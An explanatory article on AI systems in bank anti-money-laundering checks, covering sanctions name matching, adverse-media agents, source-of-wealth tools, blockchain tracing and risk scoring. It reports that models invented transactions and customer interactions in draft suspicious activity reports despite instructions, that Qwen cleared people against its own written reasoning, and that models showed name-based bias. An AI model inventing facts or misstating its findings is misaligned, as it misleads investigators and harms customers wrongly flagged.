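They ranked the methods by F1, which combines two other measures. Precision is the share of declared matches that are real. Recall is the share of real matches that the method finds, so a recall of 99% means it misses one in a hundred. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The last two columns below convert the results into errors per 10,000 pairs, of which about 7,690 are real matches.

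| Method | F1 | Precision | Recall | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSanctions' matcher | 91.33% | 84.46% | 99.42% | 45 | 1,407 |
| GPT-4o | 98.95% | 98.78% | 99.11% | 68 | 94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.45% | 99.11% | 92.05% | 611 | 64 |

GPT-4o has the best F1 of any method in the study, more than seven points above the old matcher, but the matcher misses fewer people. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which a bank has no reason to do. Choosing GPT-4o over the matcher avoids 1,313 false alarms but adds 23 misses, so the matcher is the better choice if a miss costs more than about 57 times as much as a false alarm. Clearing a false alarm may take an analyst a few minutes, while Bank of Scotland's miss cost £160,000 in penalties alone.

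The matcher and GPT-4o differ in recall by only 0.31 percentage points, and a different sample might well reverse their order. The recall gap between the matcher and Claude Opus 4.5 is much too large for that. Claude has a much higher F1 score than the matcher even though it misses 13 times as many real matches.

The scores also overstate how well every method performs. A program that always answered "match" would get an F1 of 87.0%, because 77% of the pairs are matches. A third of all pairs are matches by construction, since they record things like a post held by a person whose records the analysts had already merged. This mix of pairs has little effect on the ranking, but it is very different from a bank's alerts.

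If one alert in 1,000 were real and GPT-4o made errors at the same rates as in the study, it would escalate around 40 innocent customers along with the one real match, because it wrongly matched about 4% of the pairs that were different. The matcher wrongly matched 61% of those pairs, so it would escalate about 600 customers. Language models would still save a lot of work, but GPT-4o's precision, the share of its escalated alerts that are real, would fall from 98.78% to about 2%.

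Smith and colleagues found that the two approaches make different mistakes. The matcher relied too much on names. It gave a score of 0.98 out of 1 to two men on Pakistan's list who share a name but have different fathers and identity numbers. The language models had trouble with names in different scripts, and they treated small errors, such as a date one day off, as proof that two records described different people. The prompt's instruction to look for conflicts may have encouraged this.

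OpenSanctions now uses language models to compare records in its own data. According to OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening*, one model proposes a decision on each candidate pair and another looks for reasons to doubt it. If they disagree, the pair goes to a person. This check caught a proposed merger of the records of two Chinese politicians who had the same name but represented different provinces. But OpenSanctions has also seen models struggle with the idea that a minister of defence can later become prime minister, and if both models make the same mistake, no person will see the pair.

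### Following 1,200 listed people through both stages

Smith and colleagues used only pairs that the search had already found, so their results can't show how many listed people it misses. Huyut measured both the search and the step after it. The 12,200 synthetic customers included 1,200 listed people, with their names written as a Turkish bank might record them, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. The search used the token-set score with a threshold of 85. A second version added embeddings, which could also compare a customer's name with the original Cyrillic or Arabic on the list.

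| How the bank recorded the name | Listed people | No alert, fuzzy only | No alert, with embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact name, alias or changed word order | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Typing errors | 200 | 2 | 1 |
| Turkish spelling of a Cyrillic name | 200 | 19 | 8 |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name | 200 | 62 | 52 |
| Total | 1,200 | 83 | 61 |

With fuzzy matching alone, 83 of the 1,200 listed people raised no alert on their own entry. The three models, which a bank can run on its own machines, then judged the other 1,117. Gemma cleared 17 of them, DeepSeek 21 and Qwen 25. In total, 100 to 108 listed people got through, depending on the model. Fuzzy matching missed at least three quarters of them, so a bank that improved only the model for judging alerts would leave most of the misses in place.

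The proportions depend on Huyut's mix of names, in which a third of the listed people had a transliterated name. The search would miss far fewer people at a bank where most customers' names are spelled exactly as they are on the list. But nearly a third of the people with Arabic-origin names raised no alert, and because the formula is fixed, the same search would miss the same people again.

Embeddings recovered 22 of the 83 but produced 1,560 extra alerts, about 71 for each person found. The numbers of misses and extra alerts depended partly on the cosine threshold, which Huyut had chosen in a pilot to limit workload. The threshold was set at 0.79, the lowest value that gave ordinary customers no more than one extra alert for every ten people.

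The extra alerts also added little when a simple rule was used to review them. Huyut compared the models with a rule that cleared anyone whose birth date conflicted with the list and then used the fuzzy score for the name. The rule usually cleared people whom embeddings had found but whose fuzzy score was below 85, so it escalated only two more listed people than it had without embeddings. The models kept most of the gain because they could recognise Abdurrahman as a spelling of Abd al-Rahman.

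Because of the same skill with names, the models sent fewer innocent customers to level 2 than the rule did. On the alerts from fuzzy matching, the rule sent 298, DeepSeek 206, Qwen 86 and Gemma 7. Gemma also missed the fewest listed people, so here, at least, giving the analysts more work did not make the screening safer.

### The error that reversed the safety result

All the models and rules worked from the same 291-word written policy. They could clear an alert only if the customer's birth date conflicted with every date on the entry or the customer's name differed from every name and alias on it. Minor discrepancies in the date did not count as conflicts. In Huyut's test, these were a swapped day and month, a year off by one with the same day and month, or one changed digit in the day. Half of the 1,200 listed people were supposed to have such a discrepancy.

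Before running the models on the full set, Huyut registered a safety test. A model would pass if the 95% confidence interval for the increase in its miss rate over the date rule stayed below 2 percentage points. That threshold was generous, since 2% of 1,117 people is about 22 people. All three models passed, with upper limits between 0.8 and 1.7 percentage points.

The date rule's 20 apparent misses came from the mistake in the program that created the customers. When changing a digit of the day produced an impossible or late date, the program used the 18th instead, so a listed person born on the 31st could become a customer born on the 18th. Those dates really do conflict under the policy. The mistake affected 21 customers, 20 of whom had raised an alert.

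The rule had cleared those 20 people, as the policy required, but the scoring counted each clearance as a miss. The three models escalated in 59 of their 60 decisions on the same people, against the policy. Their scores had kept up with the rule's only because the faulty test counted these escalations as correct.

Without the affected customers, the rule missed nobody and the models missed 1.6% to 2.2%. The upper limits rose to between 2.5 and 3.2 points, so every model failed the test. The lower limits were all above zero, so the models did measurably worse than the rule. Huyut made this correction after seeing the results and didn't rerun the models on repaired data. But under this policy, a rule that only compares dates can't miss someone whose date doesn't conflict, so its zero miss rate wasn't due to chance. The problem had already appeared in the pilot, where two affected customers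 gave the rule a miss rate of 1.8%, but Huyut didn't look into it.

### Why the dates should go to a fixed rule

The models' remaining misses had different causes. Of DeepSeek's 21 misses, 18 involved treating a date as conflicting, and in 20 the date had a minor discrepancy that the model should have ignored under the policy. Most of Gemma's 17 misses involved names. It judged 11 people's names to be different when only the spelling or word order had changed. Qwen contradicted its own written reasoning by clearing people in 17 of its 24 misses.

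Huyut recommends a fixed date check, which would leave the model to judge only the name. Comparing two dates under a written policy has one right answer, and ordinary code finds it every time. Another check would compare the model's decision with its stated findings and catch contradictions like Qwen's.

Huyut did not test this combination, but the published causes of the misses allow a rough estimate. The three models made 62 misses in total, counting a person once for each model that missed them. If the models judged the names as before, a fixed date check would have prevented 30 of these misses and the consistency check another 17, leaving 15. Gemma, which looked best overall, accounts for 11 of the 15, so it would gain the least from the safeguards.

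A date rule depends on both birth dates being present and correct. Everyone on Huyut's test list had at least one recorded birth date, but real entries sometimes have none, and a person should review those entries. The rule would also clear a sanctioned man every time if his forged passport made him ten years younger, so it is only as reliable as the bank's check of the passport.

### Petrenko's namesake

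Suppose a sanctions list contains another Oleksandr Petrenko, born on 13 March 1971, one day after the customer. The names are identical, so the search gives a score of 100 and raises an alert.

The dates differ by one digit of the day, which is a minor discrepancy under Huyut's policy. Somebody may have mistyped the date when adding the man to the list, or copied it wrongly from a passport. Under a fixed rule this would not count as a conflict, and the name gives no grounds for clearing him either, so the alert would go to level 2. A language model would probably escalate it too. But DeepSeek cleared 20 of the 559 listed people whose dates had been altered, and only 1 of the 558 whose dates agreed with the list. If it cleared this man, it would probably explain that the birth dates don't match, which is true, and a busy supervisor might well accept that.

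Escalation doesn't mean the bank believes Petrenko is the sanctioned man. An analyst at level 2 can compare the place of birth, the passport number and a photograph, and may clear him within the hour. The delay does harm someone who has done nothing wrong, and for some people false matches do much more harm than that. Still, delaying Petrenko is much less serious than opening an account for the man on the list because of one digit.

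Matching is harder when the list spells the customer's name differently. Suppose Oleksandr Petrenko really were under sanctions, but the list gave his name only as Alexander Petrenko. The token-set score for the two names is 83.3. With a threshold of 85, the search would raise no alert, and the date check would never run. Adding "Oleksandr" to the entry as a variant of Alexander would raise the score to 100. OFSI expects firms with greater exposure to sanctions to enrich their lists in this way, either by buying a commercial list or by adding the variants themselves.

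## Gathering adverse media and evidence about a customer's money

Once the bank knows that Oleksandr Petrenko is not on a sanctions list, it still has to find out what the press has reported about him and where his 2.4 million euros came from. It has to search newspapers, registers and bank statements, because no official list contains this information. Collecting and preparing data takes about a quarter of the handling time for a customer check, according to the McKinsey figures in CafeF. An AI agent does this work much faster than an analyst, but it can misread what it finds or leave an important fact out of an otherwise accurate file.

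### From a search to a verdict

The adverse-media agent built by Chernakov and colleagues searches with Google and can skip social media profiles, general directories and file formats it can't read. It fetches the ten pages it keeps and strips out the menus and advertisements. If a page fails to load properly, the agent logs the failure and leaves the page out of the score.

Next the agent splits the text into passages of up to 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. Neighbouring passages overlap by 10%, so that a statement at the boundary isn't cut in half. The agent turns each passage into an embedding, and for every page and every question it picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question. It gives the language model only those passages, so if a long article mentions an inquiry once, in a passage the agent doesn't pick, the model never receives that information.

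The model then scores each page on the three questions about identity, negativity and risk. For negativity and risk, it may use only what the page explicitly states. Ten pages produce 30 scores, each with a written reason, and the agent averages the ten scores for each question. Finally, the model uses the individual page scores and reasons to rate how risky it would be to do business with this person. This rating is the customer's final score, and a short summary explains it.

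A keyword search for "arrested" flags articles about both a man arrested for fraud and a project in arrested development, while a language model can tell them apart. A bank can also add a question about a topic such as environmental crime without training a new model.

### Scores for four groups of people

Chernakov and colleagues tested the agent on four groups. The low-risk group was academics who publish often at major computer science conferences. The other three were politically exposed persons, people under US sanctions, and people on regulators' watchlists because of fines, bans or investor warnings. The table gives the mean final score for each group with three language models.

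| Group | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Politically exposed persons | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.063 |
| Regulatory watchlists | 0.179 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| Sanctioned persons | 0.863 | 0.819 | 0.730 |

Every model puts the groups in the right order, with a very large gap between the top and bottom groups. But these two groups are easy cases. A search for a sanctioned person tends to find the sanctions, and a search for a prolific academic finds papers and a university page. Most bank customers have too little written about them to fill ten pages of search results, so some of the results will be about other people.

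The watchlist group is closer to what a bank needs to find, and its mean score is below 0.2. Some of these people may have paid a small fine years ago and deserve a low score. Others may share a name with someone who takes up most of the search results. The means can't separate these explanations.

A bank also can't tell from the mean scores how many people the agent would miss. Suppose the bank sends everyone who scores at least 0.5 to an analyst. A mean of 0.18 for people on the watchlists could come from a fifth of them scoring 0.9 and the rest 0, in which case the analyst would see one in five, or from all of them scoring 0.18, in which case the analyst would see none. Even with the mean of 0.73 for sanctioned people, up to 54% of them could have scored below 0.5.

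Chernakov and colleagues also plotted the spread of scores within each group, but they didn't report error rates at any threshold. They listed the quality of the written reasons as one of their measures but published no result for it. They acknowledge that the scores are not calibrated, so a score of 0.18 doesn't mean an 18% chance.

### One bad report among ten pages

Suppose the search for Petrenko returns nine neutral pages, such as trade directories and a conference programme, and one local newspaper report about an inquiry into hospital procurement that names him. The model gives each neutral page a risk score of 0 and the report 0.9. The mean is 0.9 / 10 = 0.09, close to the 0.087 that Gemini gave the average politically exposed person. A bank that used this mean as his score would treat him like any other politician's relative.

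The study's agent can avoid that mistake because the model also receives the separate page scores before giving its final verdict, including the 0.9 and the reason for it. But the verdict is also meant to reflect how consistent the evidence is across pages, and a single local report is by definition inconsistent with the other nine. The study did not test such cases separately, so it is unclear how often the model would discount the only page that mattered.

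A bank could use the highest page score instead of the mean, but that creates more false positives. If the model wrongly gave a high score to 2% of harmless pages, and the errors were independent, about 18% of harmless customers would have at least one such page among their ten (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18). Checking those pages would add a lot of work, but an analyst could open the page for a customer like Petrenko, who may need enhanced due diligence anyway. Neither rule helps if the local report is the eleventh search result, because only the first ten are scored.

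The mean can also be too high. Suppose a court acquitted Petrenko two years after the inquiry. Newspapers often give an accusation more space than an acquittal, so the search might return nine reports of the charges and one of the verdict. If each report of the charges scores 0.9 and the report of the verdict scores 0, the mean is 0.81, about the same as the average sanctioned person's score, even though Petrenko was acquitted.

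### The wrong Oleksandr Petrenko

The news report may be about someone other than the customer, because the agent checks only the name. A date of birth helps less than it does with a sanctions list, because newspapers rarely print one. They are more likely to give an age, a town or an occupation.

Some checks on whether an article is about the customer are simple arithmetic. If an article from May 2019 describes a 52-year-old Oleksandr Petrenko, he is probably not the customer, who was 48 at the time. An agent could extract the age, and ordinary code could do the subtraction. But if the article mentions only "the businessman Petrenko", someone has to decide whether the town, the company and the dates fit the customer.

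Asking two models and trusting them only when they agree can leave many cases unresolved. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport researchers, tried this on 372 pairs of similar author names that might belong to the same person. It gave two models from the same company, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, the names, typical journals, sample paper titles and shared co-authors. The models gave the same answer for only 42% of the pairs. Sonnet labelled 154 pairs as the same person, while Haiku labelled 42 that way.

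In seven cases, both models matched the two names to one person with high confidence, and one of those matches was wrong. Kim Jeongheon and Kim Jaeik are different people who worked with the same research group, and both models gave too much weight to their shared co-authors. Seven cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but this kind of mistake matters for a bank. Petrenko and his brother share a surname, relatives and perhaps business partners, so two models could easily both match an article about "O. Petrenko" to the wrong brother.

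Another approach is to check for namesakes before the main search begins. *mimeo* (2026) describes a tool that collects the published work of well-known experts. It first runs one web search and asks a language model whether the name could refer to several notable people. If so, the user chooses one, and if no user is present, the tool stops and asks for more detail. A bank's agent could do the same, and it would be right to stop when no one is present to choose. However, the man in the local procurement report may be no more notable than the customer, and a check for notable namesakes would then miss him.

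### Reports in other languages, and reports that change in the retelling

The agent in the study handles only English-language sources. A regional Ukrainian newspaper would write the name as Олександр Петренко, and the surname might appear as Петренка because the endings of Ukrainian names change with grammatical case. An English search might not return the article, and the agent would have no suitable way to read it. The study's scores don't reflect this problem because the researchers chose politically exposed persons whose names were available in Latin letters so that an English search would work.

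Banks have started to search more widely. The Singaporean bank OCBC has an agent called HELIOS that runs background checks in several languages, including Chinese, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore banks using AI to vet private banking clients, speed up onboarding*. HELIOS also flags missing information so that staff can ask the customer for it. By the end of July 2026, the bank had used it to onboard about 50 private banking clients. With so few clients, the bank could easily have seen no serious errors even if the agent sometimes misses an important report.

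The agent can find the report and still describe it wrongly. Suppose the newspaper wrote that investigators had questioned Petrenko about a tender. A summary could turn this into "Petrenko was involved in tender fraud", and a summary of that summary might say he was convicted. None of the three questions covers whether he was a witness, a suspect, a defendant or a convict. Any of the four can appear in a very negative article, and a newspaper can explicitly state that a prosecutor accuses someone even if the accusation is false.

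The evidence that models make this mistake is indirect. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a financial institution's system for finding money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. A language model writes up the features that raised each customer's score. Despite limits in the prompt and periodic human review, it occasionally produced plausible statements that subtly misrepresented those features. The system summarised transaction data, and court reports may be harder or easier to summarise accurately, but a similarly subtle error in summarising a court report could present a suspect as a criminal.

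The agent can also overlook a later acquittal because it scores each page separately and doesn't give newer pages more weight. It scores the report of the charges without accounting for how the case ended, and if the search misses the acquittal, the file will contain no sign of it. A better design would record the date and stage of the proceedings for each report, then search specifically for the outcome. That would help customers who were acquitted and catch those who say a court cleared them when it only postponed the trial.

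### When the search finds nothing

A score of 0 can mean that ten pages about Petrenko contained nothing bad. It can also mean that the search engine had not indexed the relevant article, that the page failed to load, that the article was in Ukrainian, or that the agent picked the wrong passages. The summary could say "no adverse media found" in all these cases. Only the first is evidence in his favour, and it isn't strong, since most crimes are never reported in a newspaper.

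Nie, Liu and Wang (2025), in *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems*, measured how easily an answer can seem good when relevant evidence is missing. They created about 10,000 synthetic bank customers with accounts, transactions, addresses and sanctions links, and stored them in a database that records connections between people. An agent based on GPT-4o mini answered 200 questions about them. The measures included faithfulness, which is the extent to which the retrieved evidence supports the answer, and context recall, which is the share of the relevant evidence that the agent retrieved.

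For simple facts, such as a customer's country of residence, faithfulness was 0.95 and recall was 1.00. For questions that required several steps, such as which customers were indirectly connected to a sanctioned entity, faithfulness was 0.83 and recall was 0.46. The answers still matched the evidence fairly well, but the agent had found less than half of it. For questions about transactions, recall was 0.08.

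GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and newer ones would probably find more. But the measure is as much of a problem as the model. Checking every sentence of a draft against its cited source tests faithfulness, and a draft can pass that test with most of the evidence missing. To test recall, the analyst has to know what else the agent could have found. So the file should at least list the searches, the languages, and the pages that failed to load, and distinguish "we read ten pages about him and found nothing" from "we found no pages about him".

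### What the documents prove about his money

Petrenko says the 2.4 million euros came from selling a property. The contract of sale shows that a buyer agreed to that price, the land register shows that the property changed hands, and a bank statement shows what the buyer paid and when. Together they are good evidence of the source of funds. They are weak evidence of the source of wealth, because they don't show how he could afford the property. They also don't prove that the price was genuine. A buyer who wanted to pay a bribe could offer 2.4 million for a property worth 1.5 million, and all the documents would still match.

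Software is good at checking that documents agree. Suppose the contract gives a price of 2.4 million, a letter from the mortgage lender shows that Petrenko repaid 350,000, and taxes and fees were 150,000. He should have 1.9 million left, so a deposit of 2.4 million leaves 500,000 unexplained. The figures are in three documents, and a tired analyst who sees 2.4 million in both the contract and the account might well think everything matches.

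Several banks use AI agents for this work. Bank of Singapore (2025), which belongs to OCBC, says its Source of Wealth Assistant cut the time to write a report from ten days to one hour and made the reports more accurate. OCBC says the tool extracts information from documents, identifies gaps and prompts staff to follow them up. The Straits Times (2025) reported that the staff who look after the client review and edit the draft before it goes to an internal review team. It makes sense for these staff to review it first because they know the client best, though they may also have the most to gain if the client joins.

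Deutsche Bank's private bank introduced a similar agent in September 2026. The agent finds missing data and inconsistencies and makes a preliminary assessment for an employee to check, according to Minfin's *Deutsche Bank запустив AI-агента, який перевіряє походження статків клієнта* (2026). The bank expects the technology to help it gain 30% more new clients from emerging markets in 2026 than in 2025. That growth would bring many more files from countries where records may be harder to check.

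A student project for Deloitte at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) divides the work among several agents. One identifies the type of wealth, such as a salary or a business, and another expands the customer's account of it. Others compare the account with documents, public databases and online sources, look for gaps, and judge whether the account as a whole is credible. The division is useful because it separates the judgement of credibility, the only task that records can't settle, from the rest.

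In Petrenko's case, that judgement needs local knowledge. In the earlier figures, he bought the property for 900,000 euros on an income of 60,000 a year. If he declared that income in Ukrainian hryvnias in 2013, someone has to convert it at that year's exchange rate, because the hryvnia has since lost most of its value against the euro and today's rate would make him look much poorer than he was. Whether a medical importer could have taken the rest of the price out of the business depends on profit margins and how quickly hospitals pay. An analyst who knows the trade might see that the accounts look normal, or that they show more profit on a scanner than an honest importer would earn.

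### Bank statements and foreign-looking names

Language models make errors even in routine comparisons. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the questions that American mortgage lenders ask about an applicant's finances. Its synthetic bank statements were built from the statistics of 300 real ones, and its 47 questions came from users of a working chatbot. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an average F1 score of 80.8%.

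The researchers examined 36 of Gemini's wrong answers on questions that asked for a list of transactions. In 12, Gemini misinterpreted what a transaction was, for example by treating a personal loan as a "buy now, pay later" purchase. Another 10 were errors in matching values, such as accepting rent payments as valid although they added up to more than the application stated. The other 8 errors described here came from missing business knowledge, such as treating every wire transfer as international.

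The models did no better, and sometimes did worse, when given the official guide of Fannie Mae, a large American mortgage company. Toles and colleagues think this is because the guide deals mainly with procedure, while the models struggled with questions such as whether a monthly payment to a roommate counts as rent. A bank that gives an agent its compliance manual may get the same result, because the manual won't cover what an importer normally earns.

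The errors also tended to repeat. When Gemini got a question wrong with one set of documents, it got the same question wrong with a second set 76% of the time, compared with 7% when its first answer was right. Running the agent again is a weak check, because most of its mistakes come from false assumptions that it will make again.

One of those assumptions concerned names. The researchers added a deposit described only as "ACH CREDIT", meaning a payment through the American clearing system, and a person's name. They then asked which deposits could be of foreign origin. They changed only the name in the payment.

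| Sender's name | Deposits that the models called foreign |
|---|---|
| English | 15.7% |
| Spanish or French | 46.4% |
| Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, in Latin letters | 52.9% |
| Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, in the original script | 92.4% |

Across all the non-English names in their usual script, the models called the deposit foreign 74.0% of the time. They called a deposit from someone with a Spanish or French name foreign three times as often as one from someone with an English name, though millions of Americans have Spanish or French names. The question may have invited such answers by asking what "could" be foreign, and Arabic letters on an American bank statement are arguably unusual enough to be a weak clue, but neither point explains the difference between Spanish or French names and English ones. The models differed a great deal. GPT-5.5 never called a deposit foreign when the name was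 in Latin letters, whatever the language, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for every Arabic, Hindi and Chinese name.

For Petrenko, this could turn an ordinary payment into a risk factor. If his sister Oksana sends him money from an account at the same bank, an agent might describe it as a foreign transfer. The study didn't include Ukrainian names, so the size of the effect for him is unknown. This case is easy to fix, because the bank can read the sender's country from the payment data rather than have a language model guess it.

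Where no such data exist, Toles and colleagues suggest asking the model to rate its confidence in each transaction from 1 to 5 and keeping only those rated 5. This reduced the gap between English and non-English names from 58.3 to 33.1 percentage points and raised Gemini's overall score to 83.6%. But the share of list questions where the model left out at least one transaction that belonged in the answer rose from 0% to 3.3% for Gemini and from 1.3% to 7.7% for GPT-5.5. A mortgage lender might accept those omissions, but a bank looking for criminal money has more reason to prefer the extra false positives, provided that they don't all fall on customers with foreign names.

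### Following stolen money through the records

A bank sometimes needs to know where money was before it reached the customer. If Petrenko's buyer had paid him with money from selling cryptocurrency, for instance, an analyst might have to follow the coins back through hundreds of accounts. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an agent can trace money this way. It used 24 real incidents from 2018 to 2025, most of them thefts, and about five million transfers on Ethereum, a public blockchain. The agent, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, started each case with a few known transfers. It could look up accounts, follow money forwards or backwards, and decide when to stop.

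On average, 80.8% of the transfers it submitted belonged to the case, and it found 59.7% of those it should have found. The averages hide very different results:

| Case | Transfers to find | Transfers submitted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlusToken | 48,074 | 903 | 100% | 1.9% |
| Bybit | 199,518 | 2,085 | 94.2% | 1.0% |
| Upbit | 431,719 | 1,800 | 85.2% | 0.4% |
| ATO | 51 | 333 | 15.3% | 100% |
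| Bitpoint | 52 | 648 | 7.6% | 94.2% |
| BadgerDAO | 189 | 6 | 16.7% | 0.5% |

In the PlusToken case, a reviewer could have checked all 903 transfers the agent reported without finding a mistake, yet the agent had left out more than 98% of the 48,074 transfers. Investigators may not need every transfer if they have the main accounts, but the agent also found fewer than 3% of the accounts in each of the three largest cases. In the Upbit case, it stopped after 34 rounds of queries, although it was allowed 50.

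In the ATO and Bitpoint cases, the agent made the opposite error. It found nearly all the relevant transfers but mixed them with hundreds of unrelated ones, which in a bank could make innocent people look like accomplices. In the BadgerDAO case, the agent's queries returned all 189 relevant transfers, but it submitted only six transfers, and the only correct one was the clue it had received at the start.

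Low recall sometimes has a good reason. In the Lendf.Me case, 192 of the 193 relevant transfers that the agent saw but left out had an amount of zero. In Vulcan Forged, it excluded some payments because the stolen money had mixed with other funds and it couldn't confirm the connection, as a careful analyst might. Fu and colleagues suggest that the agent record which branches it hasn't explored and why it left transfers out. Such a record would be just as useful in a bank, which sees only its own side of most payments, whereas the agent can look up every transfer on a public blockchain.

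### Drafting the report with Co-Investigator AI

After the agent has gathered the evidence, someone has to write it up. Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, first gave raw case data to general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 and asked them to draft suspicious activity reports. The drafts were coherent in simple cases, but in complicated ones the models invented customer interactions and transactions, even when they were told not to add anything. Correcting the drafts took up all the time the models had saved. Current models are much better, but it is still worrying that an explicit instruction didn't prevent the inventions.

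Naik and colleagues therefore divided the work among specialised programs. One turns the raw data into structured summaries, and another hides names and other confidential details before the data goes to any outside language model. Statistical models then estimate which types of crime the case might involve. A planning agent uses these estimates to choose further agents, which examine factors such as unusual locations, payment volumes or high-risk countries. Another agent can search the news and sanctions lists. After these steps, a language model writes the narrative, and the hidden details are put back in so that investigators can check it.

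A separate validation agent compares the draft with the original data, including amounts, dates, places and identities, and passes any mismatch to an investigator. The investigator can edit everything, and the designers explicitly reject a system in which people only click to approve. Hiding the names may have another benefit, though nobody seems to have tested it, because a model that sees "Person 7" instead of "Oksana Petrenko" can't guess from her name that the payment came from abroad.

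These safeguards are sensible, but the published evaluation provides little evidence of whether they work. Six investigators from a financial technology company rated the drafts and the system's components from 1 to 5. Completeness averaged 3.52, which the researchers converted to 70%. Efficiency averaged 3.06, or 61% by the same conversion. The paper describes this as a time saving of about 61%, although the researchers did not measure time. The same method would have produced a saving of 20% even if every investigator had given the lowest possible rating.

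The perfect score for finding unusual locations has the same weakness. The investigators gave that component a 5, which the paper presents as "perfect accuracy". The researchers also built an automatic comparison with reports written by investigators, but they describe the results only as consistently high. They did not publish a test of the system with and without the validation agent, so readers cannot tell how many invented facts the agent catches.

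Even a perfect validation agent would miss evidence that was never collected. It can detect that a draft gives the deposit as 4.2 million euros when the data show 2.4 million, or that the draft leaves out a warning another agent produced. But if the news search never found the local report about the procurement inquiry, the report is missing from both the data and the draft, so the agent will find no discrepancy between them.

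## Scoring customer risk and setting the threshold

Once the file on Oleksandr Petrenko is ready, the bank has to reduce it to a customer risk rating, which helps determine whether he gets an ordinary or an enhanced check. A bank can calculate the rating with a formula its staff wrote or a model trained on past cases.

### A rating as a weighted sum

The simplest formula gives the customer a score from 0 to 100 on each of several factors, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

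R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are the factor scores and the w's are the weights, which add up to 1. Suppose the bank uses four factors and gives an enhanced review to anyone who reaches a threshold of 50. Petrenko's media score is only 9, because it averages one newspaper report that scored 90 with nine neutral pages.

| Factor | Score | Weight | Points | Points if the media score were 90 |
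|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 40 | 0.3 | 12 | 12 |
| Political ties | 70 | 0.3 | 21 | 21 |
| Product | 20 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 |
| Media | 9 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 18 |
| Total | | | 38.8 | 55 |

With 38.8 points, Petrenko gets the ordinary check. If the media score had been 90, the score for the report about the procurement inquiry, he would have had 55 points and an enhanced review. Averaging lowered the media score enough to prevent that review, although nobody at the bank had decided that the report was unimportant.

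The weights then reduce the effect of bad news a second time, because the media factor can add at most 20 points. Petrenko gets 37 points from the other three factors, so he needs a media score of at least 65 to reach the threshold. A customer with the same country and product scores but no political ties gets only 16 points from those three factors. A media score of 100 would bring his total to 36, so he would still get the ordinary check even if every page of the search results reported a fraud conviction.

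The formula can also contradict the law. The European Union requires enhanced measures for the brother of a serving deputy minister. If Petrenko's brother still held that post, the bank might raise Petrenko's political score to the maximum of 100, but his total would be only 47.8. So the bank needs separate rules for cases where the law requires enhanced measures. It could also send anyone with a media score above 80 to an analyst, whatever their total. That would catch the man with the fraud convictions but not Petrenko, whose media score is 9. To catch Petrenko, the bank would have to use the highest page score as well as the average.

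Weights that suit one bank may not suit another. Shinhan Bank America, the New York subsidiary of a Korean bank, paid $25 million in penalties in 2023, partly over how it rated customers' risk. According to Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus*, regulators called the automated calculation "rigid" and said its factors did not fit customers who used a lot of cash and sent many wire transfers. The bank also asked customers what account activity they expected, but ignored the answers and used their early transactions as the baseline, which makes laundering look normal if a customer does it from the first week.

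### A model that learns the weights

A statistical model takes its weights from past cases. Logistic regression, one of the simplest, also adds up weighted factors, but then converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Developers train the model on the bank's past customers, labeled 1 if the bank reported them as suspicious and 0 if it didn't. Training adjusts the b's so that the model gives high probabilities to customers labeled 1 and low probabilities to those labeled 0, as far as the factors allow.

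Suppose training sets b₀ at −8 and the weights at 0.02 for country, 0.03 for political ties, 0.01 for product and 0.04 for media. Petrenko's z is then −4.54, which gives a probability of about 1%. With a media score of 90, z is −1.3 and the probability is about 21%. Diluting the news result therefore does at least as much harm here as it did in the weighted sum, because better weights can't recover the information lost in averaging.

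More complex models, such as neural networks, can also learn how combinations of factors affect risk. For example, having a brother in the health ministry may add more to a customer's risk if the customer sells scanners to hospitals than if the customer sells flowers.

One advantage of a probability over a total like 38.8 is that the bank can check it. About one in 100 of the customers given a 1% probability should have a label of 1. But this only tests whether the model predicts the labels. The model estimates how likely this bank was to report such a customer, which can be very different from how likely the customer is to launder money.

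### Why past reports make poor labels

A bank can only report what someone has investigated, so a launderer nobody examined has the same label as an honest customer. Banks investigate the customers they already consider risky, which makes this problem worse than if they chose customers at random.

Suppose a bank has 10,000 importers and 10,000 restaurant owners as customers, and 100 people in each group launder money. Its analysts have examined a random 20% of the importers and a random 2% of the restaurant owners, and have recognised every launderer they examined. The bank's records therefore list 20 importers and two restaurant owners as launderers. A model trained on these records would rate importers as ten times as risky, although the true rate is 1% in both groups.

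If the bank follows the model, it will examine even more importers and perhaps no restaurant owners. The next set of records will show no launderers among the restaurant owners, which will look like proof that the model was right.

Testing the model on records the developers kept back won't reveal the problem, because those records have the same faulty labels. The test can even favour the worse model. If a model correctly flags one of the 98 launderers among the restaurant owners whom nobody examined, the test counts this as a false positive.

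The bank can correct for this if it knows what share of each group it examined. It examined 20% of the importers and found 20 launderers, so it divides 20 by 0.2 and gets 100 for the whole group. It examined 2% of the restaurant owners and found two, which also gives 100. In practice the correction is less reliable, because analysts don't pick customers at random within a group and two cases are too few for a good estimate. If the bank examined nobody in a group, it would be dividing zero by zero, and no statistical method could estimate how many launderers the group contains.

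For Petrenko, the bias probably works in the other direction. The law makes banks look closely at politicians' relatives, so banks record more suspicions about them than about equally dishonest people without political ties. A model trained on these records would score political ties as risky partly because of this extra scrutiny. Some of that risk is surely real, but the bank can't tell how much from its reports alone.

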